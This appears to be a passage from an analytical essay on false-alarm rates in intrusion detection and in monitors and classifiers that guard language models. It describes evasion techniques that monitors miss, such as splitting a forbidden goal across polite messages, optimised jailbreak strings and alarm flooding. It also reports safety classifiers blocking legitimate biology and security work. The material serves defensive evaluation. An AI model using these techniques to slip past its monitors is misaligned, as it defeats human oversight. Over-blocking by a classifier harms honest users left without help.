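Intrusion detection systems search the logs of a computer network for break-ins, and some of them flag anything unusual for a given user or machine. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how few false alarms such a system can afford. If $\pi$ is the share of log records that come from intrusions, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

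$$P(\text{intrusion} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, make the fraction of intrusion records $\pi = 0.00002$. Even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the 1 in 100,000 rate reduces the share of real alarms only from 67% to 58%.

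In the example with 100,000 requests, the same formula gives 0.33% as the share of alarms that are attacks at a threshold of 2. To raise that share to half at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3.3% to about 0.011%.

Too many false alarms also change how people treat the real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. Security experts had long known that an intruder should test an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could exploit a merged alarm by sending harmless nonsense until the reviewers stop looking closely.

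In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for the imagined office, while a few other systems came close to meeting the requirement. The calculation treats intrusion as a yes-or-no question, but Axelsson adds that the real task is to distinguish many kinds of intrusion, some harder to detect than others.

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) described a problem that fewer false alarms would not solve. An anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but the network's operator needs to know whether that activity is hostile. They called this difference a "semantic gap". A perplexity filter has the same gap, because it flags a string without showing whether an attacker's search program or a decoding error produced it.

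*HydroJEV* (2026), a study of cyberattacks on water networks, shows one way to narrow the gap. Its fast screen classifies each case as a specific condition, such as a normal fluctuation, a faulty sensor or an attack, instead of only flagging it as unusual. The screen closes a case by itself only if it classifies the case as benign, and passes all others on, because the most harmful mistake is to dismiss a real attack or fault. In a stricter version, a separate set of rules must also classify the case as benign before the screen can close it.

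Another option is to wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. For a language model, an operator might act only after two alarms in a row from the same user. With the invented flag rates, and if scores vary independently between messages, both messages would be flagged in 0.05% of pairs of ordinary messages and 25% of pairs of novel ones. Waiting removes random false alarms but not those caused by a lasting feature of the user, such as writing in Faroese.

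### Monitors that score harmfulness

A monitor could measure harm directly instead of oddity. Pratap and colleagues tested such a monitor on 6,000 conversations with six models, in the same audit where a perplexity filter flagged none of the fluent attacks. The attacker divided a forbidden goal into four polite messages. After each message, the monitor scored how harmful the conversation seemed and added the score to a running total, much as Alshaalan and Rodrigues did with entropy.

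The attack succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor flagged only 306 of them. It missed the other 2,220, or 88%. It also raised 523 alarms in conversations where the attack had not succeeded:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 306 | 2,220 | 12.1% |
| Attack did not succeed | 523 | 2,951 | 15.1% |

About 37% of the alarms were raised on conversations that contained a successful attack. Picking conversations at random would have done better, since 42% of all conversations contained one. The monitor raised twice as many alarms for Gemma as for DeepSeek, although only 21% of the attacks on Gemma worked, compared with 76% on DeepSeek.

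The 15.1% probably differs from the false alarm rate that honest users would experience, because the conversations Pratap and colleagues call clean appear to be failed attacks, which an operator might want to know about. The researchers also chose to use a running total themselves, because the published design didn't specify how to combine the scores. In its original test, that design had a reported success rate of 93% on a different set of attacks. The result shows that aiming a monitor at harm isn't enough if each message looks harmless, but it doesn't show that every harm monitor fails.

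Results can be much better when new attacks resemble known ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Without updates, the detector went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over nine months.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on correct labels did no better. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most new ones correctly. Self-training helped less when the researchers started with only a week of labelled data. The retrained detector then caught 97.3% of the jailbreaks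 at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% without retraining, but did slightly worse than the unchanged detector at a rate of 1%.

At these rates, a detector would find nearly all 50 attacks in the example with 100,000 requests and raise about 100 false alarms. This assumes that the 50 resemble the jailbreaks in its training data. Piet and colleagues also tested two automated attack methods that were not in the detector's training data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other, which produces optimised strings.

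The 14% is a point in favour of anomaly signals. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, perplexity filters caught almost all the strings produced by the same search program. A detector trained on known attacks can miss a new kind of attack that a crude measure of oddity would catch, if the new attack looks odd.

### When the data change

A threshold that works on test data may not work in deployment. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, examined this for 19 uncertainty scores. They set thresholds on one set of questions to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on another set. Their measure is the average gap between the target $r_i^*$ and the result $r_i$ over many targets:

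$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert r_i^* - r_i \rvert$$

If the targets are 50%, 70% and 90% and the results are 40%, 65% and 90%, the average gap is 5 percentage points. The table gives the gaps for Llama 3 8B's answers to trivia questions:

| Score | Threshold set on trivia | Set on Google search questions | Set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
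| Average surprisal of the answer | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Probe on activations | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Model's stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Semantic entropy transferred fairly well, but the model's own judgement did badly when transferred from mathematics, missing its target detection rate by about 26 points on average. An operator aiming to catch 80% of the wrong answers might then catch little more than half, or catch nearly all of them with many more false alarms. This measure doesn't count the false alarms.

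Bakman and colleagues also changed the questions. One or two typos hardly affected most scores, whereas a single typo can multiply the perplexity of a short prompt. Instructions telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation made many scores worse at finding wrong answers, though scores based on agreement between answers held up better. An attacker could add such instructions, and an operator might include them to make a chatbot sound more assured.

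A related problem arises when researchers choose a signal for one purpose and operators use it for another. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that standard novelty tests reward a score for accepting every familiar image, even those the classifier gets wrong, and penalise it for accepting unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right. If a classifier trained to tell apes from bears correctly labels a species of ape it has never seen, most users would want it to answer.

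Jaeger and colleagues therefore measured how many wrong answers remain after removing the cases with the lowest confidence scores, averaged over all thresholds. The table compares two such scores for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Any answer about an image from a new category counts as wrong.

| Test images | Errors left by top-label probability | Errors left by Mahalanobis distance |
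|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds within familiar categories | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New categories from a similar collection | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New categories from a different collection | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance was a better filter than the simple probability score for two of the three sets of new categories, but it left more than twice as many errors for new kinds within familiar categories. Across all their datasets, the researchers found that novelty detectors did best mainly on images from very different sources. Simple confidence scores were best or close to best on everything except new categories.

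This agrees with Paplhám and colleagues' finding that a method's rank at detecting novelty is a poor predictor of its rank at detecting avoidable errors. An operator who chooses a signal because it detects unfamiliar inputs may let through more mistakes on familiar ones. The evidence comes from image classifiers, so the size of the effect for language models is unknown.

### What deployed classifiers block

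Companies now publish some figures for the classifiers that guard their models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased compute by 23%. The new version flagged 0.05% in a trial on real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the compute of an intermediate design.

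The new system lowered the flag rate without weakening protection. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and nobody found one method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. These classifiers learn from examples of one kind of harm, so their results don't show what a general anomaly signal could achieve.

The 0.05% includes correct flags, so the share of requests wrongly flagged is lower. But 0.05% is an average over all requests. If biology made up 1% of requests and received all of the flags, the system would flag 5% of biology requests.

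Anthropic's help pages show that harmless users are most at risk of triggering safety filters when they include data that looks random. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that several kinds of encoded data can trigger the filters because they may resemble attempts to hide something. Its examples include Base64 strings, which represent files as plain text, and git commit hashes, the long codes that identify versions of software. The page advises users to explain why they are including such data, but an attacker can write an explanation too.

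Biologists and security researchers have a different problem, because their ordinary work involves the same subjects as harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company knowingly accepted many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5. It sent flagged biology requests to a less capable model, and justified this by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. An anonymous post from 0dev, *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biosecurity Guardrails, Reducing False Positives by 85%*, reports that a later update removed most of these false alarms.

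The decision fits the break-even calculation, in which blocking is justified if an attack would do enough harm. Using a weaker model also reduces the harm from each false alarm. If it harms an honest user a tenth as much as a refusal would, the break-even ratio at a threshold of 2 falls from about 275 to under 30, provided that the weaker model can't help the attacker.

SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes similar trouble with another model, whose users said its classifier had flagged ordinary software development, structural biology and teaching material on computer security. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* says that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and that security professionals can apply for a programme with less blocking. The application provides information about the user that the text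 of a request doesn't contain. None of these pages gives the number of honest users affected, so the total harm is hard to estimate.

### A cheap screen before a better check

The best defence of a merged alarm is that it doesn't have to decide anything. It can be a cheap screen that selects requests for a slower and more accurate check, and the check can then identify the condition. If the screen costs $c_1$ per request, the check costs $c_2$, and the screen forwards a share $p$ of the traffic, the average cost is

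$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In the example with 100,000 requests, a threshold of 2 forwards only 3.3% of the traffic to the check that needs more computation. A false alarm then uses some extra computation instead of denying an honest user an answer. Kramár and colleagues cite several studies in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy and needed little more computation than the probe alone.

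The saving depends on how many false alarms the screen raises. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives a clear example from textile inspection. If a share $\pi$ of the images shows defects, and the screen has detection rate $R$ and false alarm rate $F$, it forwards

$$p = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

About 8% of the images had defects, but the screen forwarded 53% of all images, and 85% of those forwarded were false alarms. The screen reduced the cost of running the models by only 5%. The projected saving was 45% with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

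Missed cases are a more serious limit. If the screen forwards a share $d_1$ of attacks and the check recognises a share $d_2$ of those, the system catches a share $d_1 d_2$ of all attacks, which can't exceed $d_1$. In the example, even a perfect check would find only 11 of the 50 attacks and 24 of the 150 confabulations, because the screen wouldn't forward the rest.

The screen that Cunningham and colleagues tested in an earlier stage of their project avoids most of this loss. They trained it to recognise the same harm as the check and set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It forwarded about 10% of the traffic to the check. The screen cost a third as much to run as the check, so screening everything and checking that 10% cost about 43% as much as checking everything. An anomaly signal with the invented flag rates would also forward 10% of the traffic at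 a threshold of about 1.36, but it would catch only 13 or 14 of the 50 attacks.

Some misses may be acceptable. Besides their retrained detector, Piet and colleagues built a system that first discards every request whose answer a moderation tool rates as harmless. For the rest, it separates the suspected jailbreak text from the harmful question and tries that text with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system counts the text as a jailbreak. It therefore tests how the text affects a model instead of how unusual the text looks.

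At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system caught 96% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers but only 82% of all attempts. Piet and colleagues argue that failed attempts do little damage, and that a successful jailbreak will probably turn up again if it becomes popular. This argument is reasonable for jailbreaks that many people share, but it doesn't help with an attacker who needs to succeed only once, or a user who acts on one false answer. On the two unfamiliar attack methods, the system caught 51% and 79% of the attacks that produced harmful answers, far more than the retrained detector.

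The way researchers count results can also hide the drawbacks of a two-stage system. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a defence for models that use outside tools. The defence could allow a request, deny it or refer it to a reviewer. The same run had a false alarm rate of 11.7% and a detection rate of 94.8% under one way of counting referrals, and rates of 1.5% and 0.8% under another. Neither pair of figures shows that the defence referred 68.5% of all traffic, which would be unworkable in most deployments.

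An anomaly signal could instead run beside a trained detector, and either could send a request to the check. Suppose the detector by Piet and colleagues catches the invented fluent attacks as often as it caught known jailbreaks, and the anomaly signal uses a threshold of 3. Together they would forward about 775 of the 100,000 requests, including 49 of the 50 attacks. This estimate is optimistic, because fluent attacks split across polite messages might escape both. The pair would still miss about 147 of the 150 confabulations, so the operator would need another signal, computed from the answers, to find them.
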